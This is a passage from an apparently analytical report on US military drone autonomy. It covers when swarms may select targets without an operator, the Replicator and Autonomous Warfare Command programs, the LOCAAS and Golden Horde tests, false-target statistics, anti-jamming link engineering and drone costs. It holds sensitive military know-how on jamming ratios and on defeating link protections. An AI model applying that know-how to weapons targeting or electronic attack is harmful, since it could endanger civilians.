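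Only the last remedy lets the drones select targets, and how often they would do so depends on the reason for using it. If the reason is jamming, the permission needs to apply only while the link is down, so jamming does not justify letting a swarm choose its own targets when the link is working. A permission based on operators' limited attention would apply for the whole mission, even when a person is available and connected.

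Supporters of delegation can reply that adding operators defeats the purpose of a swarm, which is to let a few people control a large force. This is a strong argument against having a person approve every movement or search, but a weaker one against having a person approve every attack, because the number of approvals depends on the number of weapons. If a swarm of 200 drones carries 20 missiles, one operator who spends 20 seconds on each shot needs less than seven minutes. Approving each attack is hardest when many targets appear at once, or when every drone is a weapon that destroys itself by hitting its target.

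### Replicator buys a network and a coordinator

The Pentagon chose one-way attack drones of that kind, among other systems, for its Replicator initiative, which it launched in August 2023. It planned to deliver large numbers of "attritable" autonomous systems by August 2025, according to Army Technology's *US DIU awards software contracts for Replicator initiative*. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, ran two software competitions to support these systems and announced the winners on November 20, 2024.

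One competition, Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT), attracted 130 proposals from 119 companies, Breaking Defense reported, and DIU gave prototype contracts to Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat. Their task was "improving the resilience" of command and control, according to DefenseScoop, so ORIENT was an attempt to keep people in contact with the drones.

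The other, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, or ACT, attracted 165 proposals from 132 companies. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero won contracts. Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) quotes its aim as the "automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets". This mostly addresses the attention limit, since software has to coordinate that many assets whether or not anyone is jamming the link. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) says the assets include boats and ground vehicles as well as aircraft.

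Official and company descriptions differ on how bad a link the software has to tolerate. About a week before the awards, the Pentagon said in a statement on Replicator that the software would help systems collaborate autonomously and "remain resilient in the face of jamming". A network that slows down but keeps working would fit that description. In ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), Anduril said its software would coordinate thousands of systems where communications and satellite navigation are "denied". Doing that with no communications at all would be far more ambitious, so Anduril probably meant that the drones could lose contact with their operators but still reach one another.

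DIU's announced aims for ORIENT and ACT cover communication and coordination. They do not include attacking without contact with an operator, or set a rule for who approves an attack. Directive 3000.09 still applied to any armed drone that used the software.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under U.S. Special Operations Command. In January 2026, the group, DIU and the Navy opened a $100 million prize competition for "orchestrator" software, which would turn a commander's plain-language orders into tasks for many uncrewed vehicles. In its AI strategy that month, the Pentagon also announced Swarm Forge, a competitive program in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI.

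An orchestrator mainly reduces the attention a commander needs to direct the drones. It makes orders quicker to give, but the commander still needs a working link to send them. It could also make it harder to tell who selected a target. Suppose a commander says, "Destroy the launchers along this road." If the commander has already seen four launchers there, the order may count as selecting a specific group. If nobody has seen any, the software has to find vehicles that fit the description. It could then list them and ask for approval, or attack them immediately. Attacking immediately would make the drone an autonomous weapon, even though the commander's words were the same. Designers would therefore have to specify which orders need a second confirmation, and what happens if the link fails before the drones receive it.

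The Pentagon has since concentrated on who should manage its drones. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and its job would be to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*).

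The Army created its own autonomy command within days of the speech, according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026). Each of the other services is also due to set up a component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. Creating the command requires a law, and officials are due to confer with Congress by the end of December about giving the command the power to buy equipment and some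 other powers of a military service. If Congress does not act, Hegseth is expected to delegate whatever authority is already available, according to the memo.

The memo assigns the command to build large numbers of affordable drones quickly and adapt them as a war goes on. This mission does not cover how the drones should behave without a link or who should approve their attacks. But buying powers could give the command a strong influence over both. It could require every drone it bought to follow the same lost-link rules and to record which person, if any, had selected each target. Without a common rule, two drones from different services might be sent on the same mission and, if the link failed, one might hold its fire while the other attacked.

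## What changes when the target can move?

If a drone loses its link on the way to a bridge, people have already chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians and reviewed the attack for legality, and the bridge will still be there. If the target is a missile launcher on a truck, it may have moved by the time the drone arrives. The drone then has to search for it and determine whether the truck it finds is the right one. How much the software has to decide without an operator therefore depends on the kind of target.

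The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), sorts targets by how they move. Fixed targets cannot move. Transportable targets, which planners often call relocatable, work from a fixed position, but their crews can pack them up and move them. Mobile targets operate on the move or after very little setup. The manual also defines "dwell time" as how long a target is likely to stay in one place. For a drone that arrives in 40 minutes, a radar that usually stays put for two days is almost as easy a target as a fixed one.

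Even when a target cannot move, a choice made before takeoff may no longer be right when the drone arrives. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to associate advance planning with fixed targets and last-minute attacks with mobile ones. Its doctrine mentions a building that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. A drone could easily find that building but lack the information to determine whether there was any reason to attack it.

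### Twenty kilometers in half an hour

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher, and a drone takes 30 minutes to reach the place. If the launcher drives off at 40 kilometers per hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometers:

area = π × (speed × time)² = π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square kilometers

The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour it is about 5,000 square kilometers. These are upper limits, because trucks mostly follow roads. If there is only one road, the launcher is somewhere along 40 kilometers of it.

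Searching such an area takes many drones. In the 1990s, the Air Force began developing a small search missile called LOCAAS. FAS's *ATD Objectives* gives its goals as searching 4 square kilometers per minute and 50 in total. About 25 of these missiles could cover 1,260 square kilometers once. But at the 30-minute mark the area is growing by about 84 square kilometers every minute, and the launcher may drive into a part they have already searched. A fresh position from a satellite would help far more than a better search pattern, and a drone needs only a working receiver to get it.

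Pentagon planners faced this problem during the Cold War. A mid-1980s report in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* divided relocatable targets into "predictable" ones, which could go only to certain known sites, and "unpredictable" ones, such as mobile missiles, which could go almost anywhere. It found "no quick fix". One plan was to send B-52 bombers to search by eye, in daylight, for Soviet SS-25 missiles in areas where the missiles were known to operate. A B-52 can search without a communications link because its crew can judge what they see, while a drone would need software to do the same.

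Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) found in *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* that enemy forces were also increasingly using civilian traffic, woods and built-up areas as cover. Experience in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo had shown that this worked, particularly for long-range mobile missiles.

### Between a bridge and "any launcher"

Many targets fall between a fixed site and a vehicle that could be anywhere. The table shows how the work shifts from people to software if the drone arrives out of contact.

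| Target | What people can settle before launch | What the software must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge | The target, the weapon and the likely harm to civilians | Whether this is the right place |
| A radar that moves between four known sites | The radar, and a check of each site | Which site it is at, if any |
| A named ship in a known area | The ship and the area | Which of the ships there it is |
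| A launcher last seen an hour ago | The launcher and its surroundings at that time | Whether the launcher it finds is the same one |
| Any launcher of one type in a marked zone | The type, the zone and a time limit | Which vehicles are launchers, and which to attack |

The radar is the easiest of the moving targets because the software only has to search four sites, and planners can check each one for nearby houses and forbid an attack there if the risk is too high.

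A ship can be harder to locate than a truck. At 25 knots (46 kilometers per hour), it could be anywhere in about 1,700 square kilometers of open water after half an hour. It has no cover there, but other ships may be nearby. A sensor that recognizes ships by their shape may be unable to tell one from another of the same class, so an approval to attack one could, in practice, cover both.

The launcher last seen an hour ago is the hardest case to fit into Pentagon policy. A weapon designed to attack only that launcher is semi-autonomous, because an operator chose the target. But launchers of the same model look alike, so unless something has tracked the launcher continuously, the software can establish only that it has found one of the right type near the original's last known position. Without a limit on how long the approval lasts, an order to attack one vehicle gradually becomes permission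 to attack any vehicle of that type. One safeguard would be to let the approval expire after a set time without a sighting, or as soon as a second launcher of that type could have reached the area.

Movement also weakens the checks people make before an attack. The Air Force normally plans deliberate attacks 72 to 96 hours ahead. *JP 3-60* describes mobile ballistic missiles as "known but not located", so staff can prepare an attack on one without knowing where it will happen. Under the manual, the same general standards apply to targets that turn up late, but staff may know less about them before the attack. Lawyers can review the type of target and the weapon in advance, but they can't check whether the launcher will be parked beside an apartment building.

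### Golden Horde: bombs that could switch targets

The Air Force's Golden Horde program tested weapons that could change targets after release, within limits people had set. In 2019 the service stopped developing a new swarming cruise missile and put the money into making existing weapons cooperate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL's New Goal*. Brigadier General Anthony Genatempo, then in charge of weapons programs, gave an example in which two weapons destroy a target four minutes before two more are due to hit it. The later pair would use those four minutes to switch to "Target B".

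For the tests, engineers modified the Small Diameter Bomb, an unpowered glide bomb. They added a radio for exchanging data between bombs, a processor to run the cooperation software, and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

| Date | Bombs released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2020 | 2, from one F-16 | The bombs made contact, detected a jammer and ranked two other targets above it, but hit a fallback location |
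| February 19, 2021 | 4, from one F-16 | The bombs identified a "pop-up target", divided several targets among themselves and struck at coordinated times |
| May 25, 2021 | 6, from two F-16s | A ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target; two bombs hit one location together, and two others made a coordinated attack on two targets |

The first test failed at the last step because the team had loaded the bombs' software incorrectly, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021). The new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, so both bombs flew to a "failsafe target location" instead. The team corrected the software and checked it in simulation before the second flight, according to the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*.

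A glide bomb cannot circle or fly home, so planners must decide beforehand where it will come down if it has nothing to attack. The first test is evidence that such a fallback can work when commands are missing. It does not cover the more dangerous fault, in which the software sends the navigation system a valid command to go to the wrong place.

The bombs could reassign targets among themselves and change when they hit them, but they could not add targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum* states that the weapons attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has "previously selected". Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon by the same limit. Before release, planners load a playbook of group behaviors, along with rules of engagement that list the acceptable options and what to do if none is available.

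This limit is hard to reconcile with the pop-up target in the second test. The operator may have selected that object before the flight, and the bombs may have detected it only when it appeared or began transmitting. But if planners listed only a type of target, such as "any GPS jammer", then the bombs selected the individual target, which would make them autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The laboratory did not say which happened. When it announced the first test, it called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed preset rules and approved plays, but the directive does not use that criterion.

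The War Zone's *Golden Horde Swarming Munitions Program Back On Target* suggested that a swarm of missiles could eventually launch before anyone had identified a target, then loiter until targets appeared. Golden Horde's rules did not allow that, and its bombs could not loiter.

The three tests are good evidence that real weapons can share data and reassign targets in the minutes before impact, but weak evidence about moving targets. The official accounts do not mention any target that moved, and a seeker that follows a jammer's signal does not have to distinguish a launcher from a fuel truck. The new target assignment in the third test also came from outside the group, over a working link, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). The laboratory canceled plans to fly cooperating decoy missiles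 and moved the work largely into simulation.

### LOCAAS: a missile that looked for vehicles

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was meant to do the searching that Golden Horde left out. According to FAS's *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs*, the aim was to destroy mobile targets without being given their precise location. FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* says the weapon would weigh 90 to 100 pounds (about 43 kilograms), fly for up to 30 minutes on a small jet engine, and cost about $30,000. A laser radar would measure the shapes of objects on the ground, and software would compare them with those of missile launchers, air defense vehicles and tanks. The Air Force wanted it to distinguish one type of target from another, and targets from "non-combatants".

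In 1997, officials dropped a proposal for a larger demonstration, partly because they considered the laser radar and its recognition software immature, according to FAS's *Powered LOCAAS ACTD*. The Army had also declined to contribute money.

The flight tests went well, according to the manufacturer. Warwick reported in Flight International that in one early flight, an unpowered version released 1.8 kilometers away picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tanks. Lockheed Martin (2003) said that in a later test, the missile found the right target among several "confuser" vehicles and photographed it with a camera that replaced the warhead. These tests show that the idea could work, but the testers had chosen every vehicle on the range.

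The Air Force originally designed LOCAAS to work without an operator, but worked on adding one in the program's later years. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the program's future might depend on a "man-in-the-loop" capability. In June 2003 Lockheed Martin won $12 million to develop a related munition that would report the targets it detected and wait for permission to attack one of them (Lockheed Martin, 2003). In October 2005 an operator used a satellite link to redirect a LOCAAS in flight to a moving vehicle, and could also have commanded it to break off or abort. This was the last of five flights, one of which carried a live warhead, according to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005). Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* later listed the program as canceled,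 but it is unclear whether doubts about its autonomy played a part.

Research for weapons like LOCAAS also produced a clear account of how a search goes wrong. Such a munition has one warhead, so its first attack on a wrong object ends its search. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, worked out the chance that it gets as far as the real target:

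chance of reaching the target = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

A is the area to search. The false target attack rate, α, is the average number of wrong objects per square kilometer that the software would attack. If those objects are scattered randomly, the chance of searching an area a without attacking one is e^(−αa). The real target is equally likely to be anywhere, so the formula averages that chance over the whole area.

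The next table applies the formula to 50 square kilometers. It uses Jacques's assumptions that the software recognizes a real target 80 percent of the time and that an attack on a real target destroys it 80 percent of the time. The last column shows the results if the launcher has already left.

| False attacks per square kilometer | Chance of destroying the target | Chance of attacking something else if no target is there |
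|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 62% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 99% |

At the middle rate, if 25 munitions each search 50 square kilometers of the area where the launcher might be, the chance that one of them destroys it is about even. About ten would attack something else.

The false attack rate depends on the search area as well as the software. Jacques notes that the rate would be much lower for a Scud launcher in a desert than for a command van near a highway junction. A commander therefore cannot judge the risk of a search from the software's test results alone.

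Cooperation between munitions helps with some of this. In simulations, *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001) found that having several munitions attack the same target could make up for weak warheads but not for a high false attack rate. A 2002 thesis, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found that having munitions identify objects together significantly reduced false attacks. However, Jacques warns that munitions flying the same path in the same direction tend to make the same mistakes. Confirmation from a second munition is therefore much more useful if it viewed the object from another angle.

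### Why half the targets may be false

Even accurate software can produce many false targets if real ones are rare. Suppose a drone examines 200 objects, of which 5 are launchers. Its software detects 90 percent of launchers and wrongly declares 2 percent of other objects to be launchers. On average, it declares 4.5 of the 5 launchers and 3.9 of the 195 other objects:

share of declared targets that are real = 4.5 / (4.5 + 3.9) ≈ 54%

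Nearly half the declared targets are false, although the software correctly classifies 98 percent of the objects it sees. With a working link, an operator could look at the eight or nine candidates and reject the false ones. A drone allowed to attack whatever its software declares a target would attack all of them if it had enough weapons.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most. All the figures are invented.

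| Situation | Real targets declared | False targets declared | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.5 | 3.9 | 54% |
| Software detects every launcher | 5 | 3.9 | 56% |
| False alarms fall from 2% to 0.2% | 4.5 | 0.39 | 92% |
| Ten times as many other objects | 4.5 | 39 | 10% |
| Enemy adds 5 decoys, each with a 60% chance of fooling the software | 4.5 | 6.9 | 39% |
| Drone checks one known site with 1 launcher and 2 other vehicles | 0.9 | 0.04 | 96% |

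Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, which hardly helps at all. The same software that is right about half the time in a wide search is right 96 percent of the time at the single site, because there is so little else there to mistake for a launcher. Commanders can therefore make a cut-off drone much more reliable by giving it a smaller area to search.

A confidence figure on an operator's screen can hide this problem. CODE's software labeled an object an SA-12 missile system with 90 percent confidence. Operators could expect nine out of ten such labels to be correct in a real war only if engineers had checked the software's scores against places with a similar mix of launchers, trucks and decoys.

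Recognition software has improved greatly since LOCAAS, so that program's record is a poor guide to what a current drone could do. Outsiders would need to know a current drone's error rates against decoys, camouflage and terrain that its developers had not used for training. The military seldom publishes such figures, and the public accounts of Golden Horde and CODE include none.

### How much does a clean test prove?

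Suppose testers show the software 300 objects that are not targets, and it makes no mistakes. If its true false alarm rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. But they cannot rule out a rate just under 1 percent, at which the software would still, on average, mistake almost two of the 195 other objects in the earlier example for targets. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

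Weapon drops alone cannot supply such numbers. Golden Horde released 12 bombs in three tests. Even if all 12 had worked perfectly and counted as separate trials, the result would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. Testers can collect far more trials of target recognition by carrying the seeker on an ordinary aircraft and recording what it would have attacked. The LOCAAS plan called for at least three series of these flights, each four weeks long and in a different region, including trials against known countermeasures.

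The number of trials is also misleading if the trials are too similar. Flying past the same truck 300 times in the same desert gives little evidence of how the software would perform on a different vehicle, or over a wet forest or a town. A software update that affects recognition can make the earlier trials irrelevant. The enemy can change the conditions after testing ends, for example by building a new kind of decoy.

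## Is a better radio or more autonomy the cheaper answer?

Proving that recognition software is reliable can take thousands of trials. A program could instead spend the money for those trials on a link that lets a person look at the target. The better purchase depends mostly on what the aircraft costs and how much each option improves its chances of success.

### What a jammer has to overcome

A jammer blocks a link by drowning out the wanted signal at the receiver. Engineers describe this with the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the jamming divided by the power of the wanted signal when both arrive. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* gives a formula for it. Rearranged, and without a term for losses, it is:

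J/S = (Pⱼ Gⱼ / Pₜ Gₜ) × (Aⱼ / Aₜ) × (Rₜ / Rⱼ)²

The subscript j stands for the jammer and t for the friendly transmitter.

- P is the power each one transmits.
- G is the gain of each one's antenna toward the receiver.
- A is the gain of the receiver's own antenna toward each of them.
- R is the distance from each of them to the receiver.

Suppose an enemy can block a wingman's link from up to 100 kilometers away. Engineers then add 20 decibels of protection, so the link can tolerate 100 times as much jamming. Because the jamming power that reaches the link falls with the square of distance, the jammer now has to come within 10 kilometers. The area in which it can block the link shrinks to a hundredth of its original size.

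Shortening the link to a tenth of its length helps as much, because Rₜ is squared too. If the pilot directs the wingman from 20 kilometers away instead of 200, the jammer again has to come within 10 kilometers.

The formula assumes clear space between the antennas. Close to the ground, signals fade faster, sometimes with the fourth power of distance. In that case, a 20-decibel improvement would force the jammer to move only about three times closer, so small drones that fly low may gain less from a better radio than jets do at altitude.

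Jamming affects the receiver, not the transmitter. Commands arrive at the drone, which may be right above the enemy, while video arrives at the operator's antenna, which may be far behind the front. A jammer near the target can therefore block the commands while the operator still receives video.

### Ways to protect a link

Spread spectrum radios use a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs. The friendly receiver has the spreading pattern and can pick out the signal, but the jammer has to cover the whole band. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains, in its discussion of radar, that only jamming power inside the receiver's band interferes with it. If a radio hops unpredictably among 100 channels, a jammer that cannot follow it has to split its power among all of them, which reduces the jamming power in each channel by 20 decibels.

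Spread-spectrum radios resist jamming best when they send short messages. In one common form, the gain is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. Over a band 10 megahertz wide, a link carrying 10 kilobits per second gains a factor of 1,000, or 30 decibels, while a video link carrying 10 megabits per second gains nothing. Spending on autonomy software that turns video into a line of text on board the aircraft therefore also makes the radio link harder to jam.

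An adaptive antenna combines several small elements and adjusts them until it receives almost nothing from the jammer's direction, which reduces Aⱼ. A four-element array can typically cancel up to three jammers, so an enemy can respond by adding a fourth jammer.

Directional antennas instead strengthen the wanted signal. JED's *Jamming efficacy of communications links* (2022) notes that a higher-gain antenna helps in both transmitting and receiving. If the antennas at both ends each have 10 decibels more gain toward the other, the received signal is 20 decibels stronger.

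A satellite terminal on a drone points upward, so jammers on the ground are outside its main beam. LUCAS (Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), an American one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136, appears to carry a Starlink terminal. US forces first used the drone in combat on February 28, 2026. DroneXL's *LUCAS Drone’s Starlink Terminal Alarms Russian Military Analysts* (2026) reports that Russian commentators warned the terminal's narrow beam would make it almost impossible to jam with conventional equipment. They were not responding to a jamming test.

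Relays shorten each hop, but one placed halfway along a link gains only 6 decibels, and cutting every hop to a tenth of the original distance would take nine. A single relay close to the drone can still be very useful if the relay's own receiver is out of the jammer's range.

At short range, a drone can replace its radio link with a thin optical fiber that it unrolls as it flies. An enemy cannot jam the fiber, but the fiber can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can fly.

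### What the aircraft cost

The cheapest aircraft here come from the Drone Dominance Program, through which the Pentagon aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, most of them for one-way attacks. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan to cut the price per drone from $5,000 to $2,300 over four rounds. For the second round, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) set the price at $4,500 for a drone that can strike up to about 20 kilometers away and $3,500 for one for fighting inside buildings and trenches.

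LUCAS costs about $35,000, according to The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement*, although other reporting puts the Pentagon's initial price at $30,000. Trevithick (2026) reports in *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* that the Valkyrie, the Marine Corps' future wingman, now costs $6 million to $8 million.

The price of the Air Force's CCA is less certain. Kendall's original estimate was about $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026). Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) reported that Colonel Helfrich said in March 2026 that the program was below that target. The Air Force has asked for nearly $1 billion to buy aircraft in 2027, but its budget documents do not give a quantity. Analysts estimate about 30 aircraft, or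 about $33 million each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* calculates that the money would cover about 40 if the price fell below $25 million. The request also pays for initial spare parts, so dividing it by the number of aircraft overstates the unit price.

| Aircraft | Price each, 2026 | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, close quarters | $3,500 | Drone, spares, training and a share of the control equipment; each munition is $3,250 extra |
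| Drone Dominance, long range | $4,500 | The same |
| LUCAS | $30,000–35,000 | Drone; satellite service is extra |
| MQ-58 Valkyrie | $6–8 million | Aircraft; payloads may be extra |
| CCA, first increment | Below $30 million | Aircraft; mission software may be extra |

*U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the mission software is contracted separately. The price of the aircraft may therefore leave out much of the cost of its autonomy.

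Public prices for military radios are much harder to find, and the most useful one comes from a dispute over LUCAS drones. Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, reported for Reuters that the Pentagon had been paying SpaceX about $5,000 per terminal for a connection. SpaceX argued that the drones were using a tier of service worth $25,000 a month. Pentagon officials replied that this tier was meant for aircraft, not for drones that use it for minutes or hours, but eventually agreed to pay. A Pentagon spokesperson and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both said the report was wrong, so the $25,000 figure is disputed. It is also a fee for service, not the price of the terminal.

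### How much is a radio worth?

Take a drone that costs c and succeeds with probability p without a protected radio. The average cost of one success is c/p. If a radio costing r raises the probability to q, the average cost becomes (c + r)/q. The radio pays for itself as long as (c + r)/q is less than c/p, which gives:

r < c × (q/p − 1)

A radio that doubles the chance of success is worth as much as the aircraft, which is $35,000 for a LUCAS or $25 million for a wingman that costs that much. The table also shows a radio that raises the chance by only a tenth, for example from 50 to 55 percent. The LUCAS price includes its munition, since a failed attack wastes both.

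| Aircraft | Cost (c) | Radio's worth if success doubles | Radio's worth if success rises by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small long-range drone with munition | $7,750 | $7,750 | $775 |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | $35,000 | $3,500 |
| Valkyrie | $7 million | $7 million | $700,000 |
| CCA | $25 million | $25 million | $2.5 million |

Even a small improvement in the chance of success can justify a very expensive radio on a $25 million aircraft. To justify its cost on a $7,750 drone, a $25,000 connection would have to make success more than four times as likely.

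LUCAS falls between them. At the old fee of $5,000, the connection had to raise the chance of success by about 14 percent, say from 40 to 46 percent. At $25,000, it has to raise it by about 71 percent, from 40 to about 69 percent. Whether the connection helps that much depends on the target. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* points out that LUCAS does not need a terminal to hit fixed coordinates. Against a launcher that may have moved, an updated position could easily double the drone's chance of success.

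Not every drone in a group needs a terminal, because a few can act as relays for the rest, as TWZ also notes. Suppose ten drones share two terminals at $25,000 each. The connection then costs $5,000 per drone, no more than the old fee, plus the short-range radios between them. But if the enemy shoots down both drones with terminals, the operator loses contact with the whole group.

Reusable aircraft do not change the formula much if the radio stays on the aircraft, because the costs of the aircraft and the radio are spread over the same number of flights. But a monthly subscription is better value for a wingman, which could use a month's service on many flights, than for a one-way drone, which uses it once.

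The formula can also undervalue a radio when one particular target has to be destroyed. Suppose a radio costs as much as the drone and raises its chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. Buying the radio and buying a second drone are then equally good by the formula. But the chance that at least one of two drones without radios succeeds is only 64 percent, because sometimes both hit the target and one is wasted. The figure may be even lower, since a jammer that stops one drone is likely to stop the other.

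None of these success rates is public. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced that all 11 drone types that flew long-distance tests in its second Drone Dominance competition had reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 kilometers in the first (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Some of that improvement comes from selection, because a long-range drone had to fly 10 kilometers in a qualifying round to enter the second competition. A drone type that reached 15 kilometers may also have failed to on other flights. The comparison measures range, so it doesn't give p or q for a jammed link.

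### Software is cheap to copy

The break-even formula also applies to autonomy. If onboard software and the equipment to run it raise the chance of success from p to s, they are worth up to c(s/p − 1) per aircraft.

Copying the software costs almost nothing, but each aircraft still needs a processor, suitable sensors and enough power to run them. Drone Dominance suppliers have to provide night vision on only a fifth of their drones, so target recognition software might work only in daylight on the rest.

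Development and testing are large fixed costs, so their cost per aircraft depends heavily on how many aircraft are bought. If writing and testing the software cost $60 million, it would add $120,000 to each of the 500 CCA that the Air Force plans to buy, less than half a percent of a $25 million price. Spread over 1,000 LUCAS drones, it would add $60,000 each, more than the price of the drone itself.

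A small-drone company has even less to spend on software. The largest order on offer for long-range drones in the second Drone Dominance round was for 8,000 drones at $4,500 each, or $36 million before munitions. A company that won it could not spend $60 million on its own software, so it would have to license software or write something much simpler.

Testing is also a recurring cost, because software updates can require new trials. Test results from one aircraft also do not carry over to another with a different camera, even if both run the same code. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the page where companies find the program's requests, now lists a software safety program for weaponized drones among the third-round documents. Suppliers therefore probably face safety costs on top of the price of the code.

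A modest amount of autonomy may be enough. With "pixel locking", the operator marks a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. If the link drops in the last few seconds, as it often does when a drone dives behind trees or buildings, the drone can still attack the target the operator chose. This needs far less software than a drone would need to search a valley for launchers, and the drone would still count as a semi-autonomous weapon.

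### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula counts a failed mission only as a lost drone, but a drone that attacks the wrong object can do far more damage than one that crashes in a field.

Suppose that either of two upgrades gives a LUCAS a 70 percent chance of success. A satellite connection costs $25,000 and onboard recognition costs $5,000, so autonomy saves $20,000 per launch. Now suppose the software hits the wrong target on 4 percent of launches and an operator does so on 1 percent. The extra 3 percentage points outweigh the saving if the average wrong strike costs more than $20,000 / 0.03, or about $670,000. Hitting one friendly tank could cost more than that, and killing a bus full of civilians is hard to price. Commanders could reasonably refuse to treat those deaths as an expense and set a limit on wrong strikes before comparing prices.

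The price of a link also excludes the cost of operators, which may be high even with a cheap radio if each drone needs an operator's full attention. Transmitting may also expose the drone to the enemy. But a link lets the operator recall the drone, redirect it or see whether the attack worked, which has some value even when the original mission fails.

A satellite link can fail even if it can't be jammed. Reuters reported that a worldwide Starlink outage in the summer of 2025 cut off uncrewed boats during US Navy tests. Defense News' *What is Starshield, SpaceX’s military version of Starlink?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ukraine said SpaceX had restricted "military-grade" service, which hampered its drone strikes. Musk replied that the US government controls Starshield, the military version of the network, and that the military or the president decides any limits on it. American forces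 have less reason than Ukraine to fear a deliberate restriction by their own government, but an outage would affect them too. If the service is down 5 percent of the time, q falls accordingly, and all the drones fail at the same time.

### Do low prices push programs toward delegation?

The argument for autonomy is that a program with a strict price limit cannot afford a protected link on every drone, so it will buy software that makes the link unnecessary. Drone Dominance offers some support for this. According to S2MARTS, the Pentagon expects drones with features such as automatic target recognition and the ability to continue a mission "after the command link is severed" to do better in the competition than simple ones that need constant piloting. The Pentagon has since also listed target recognition as desirable for larger, reusable bomber drones, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon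 adds bombers to Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

But the Pentagon required a wireless command link in the second round and left those autonomous features optional. It also listed pixel locking and automatic target recognition as examples of the same feature, although the operator still chooses the target with pixel locking and may not with automatic target recognition. A company could therefore earn credit for reliable autonomy with a drone that only locks onto targets an operator has chosen.

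The program's rules also make a better link easier to afford, because suppliers deliver one set of reusable equipment, including radios and any relay drones, for every 20 attack drones. A $10,000 relay therefore adds only $500 to the cost of each attack drone. Suppliers may also offer fiber, in which case a tenth of their drones must come with at least 20 kilometers of it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, an earlier preview of the round, reports that drones with fiber must have another way to communicate.

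In December 2025 the Pentagon was also looking for better links for attack drones. NSIN's *Project GI* (2025) asks companies for ways to guarantee two-way contact under DDIL conditions at ranges of 20 kilometers or more. It lists directional antennas, mesh networks and fiber as examples that have worked in combat, and asks for a price that makes sense for the effect achieved.

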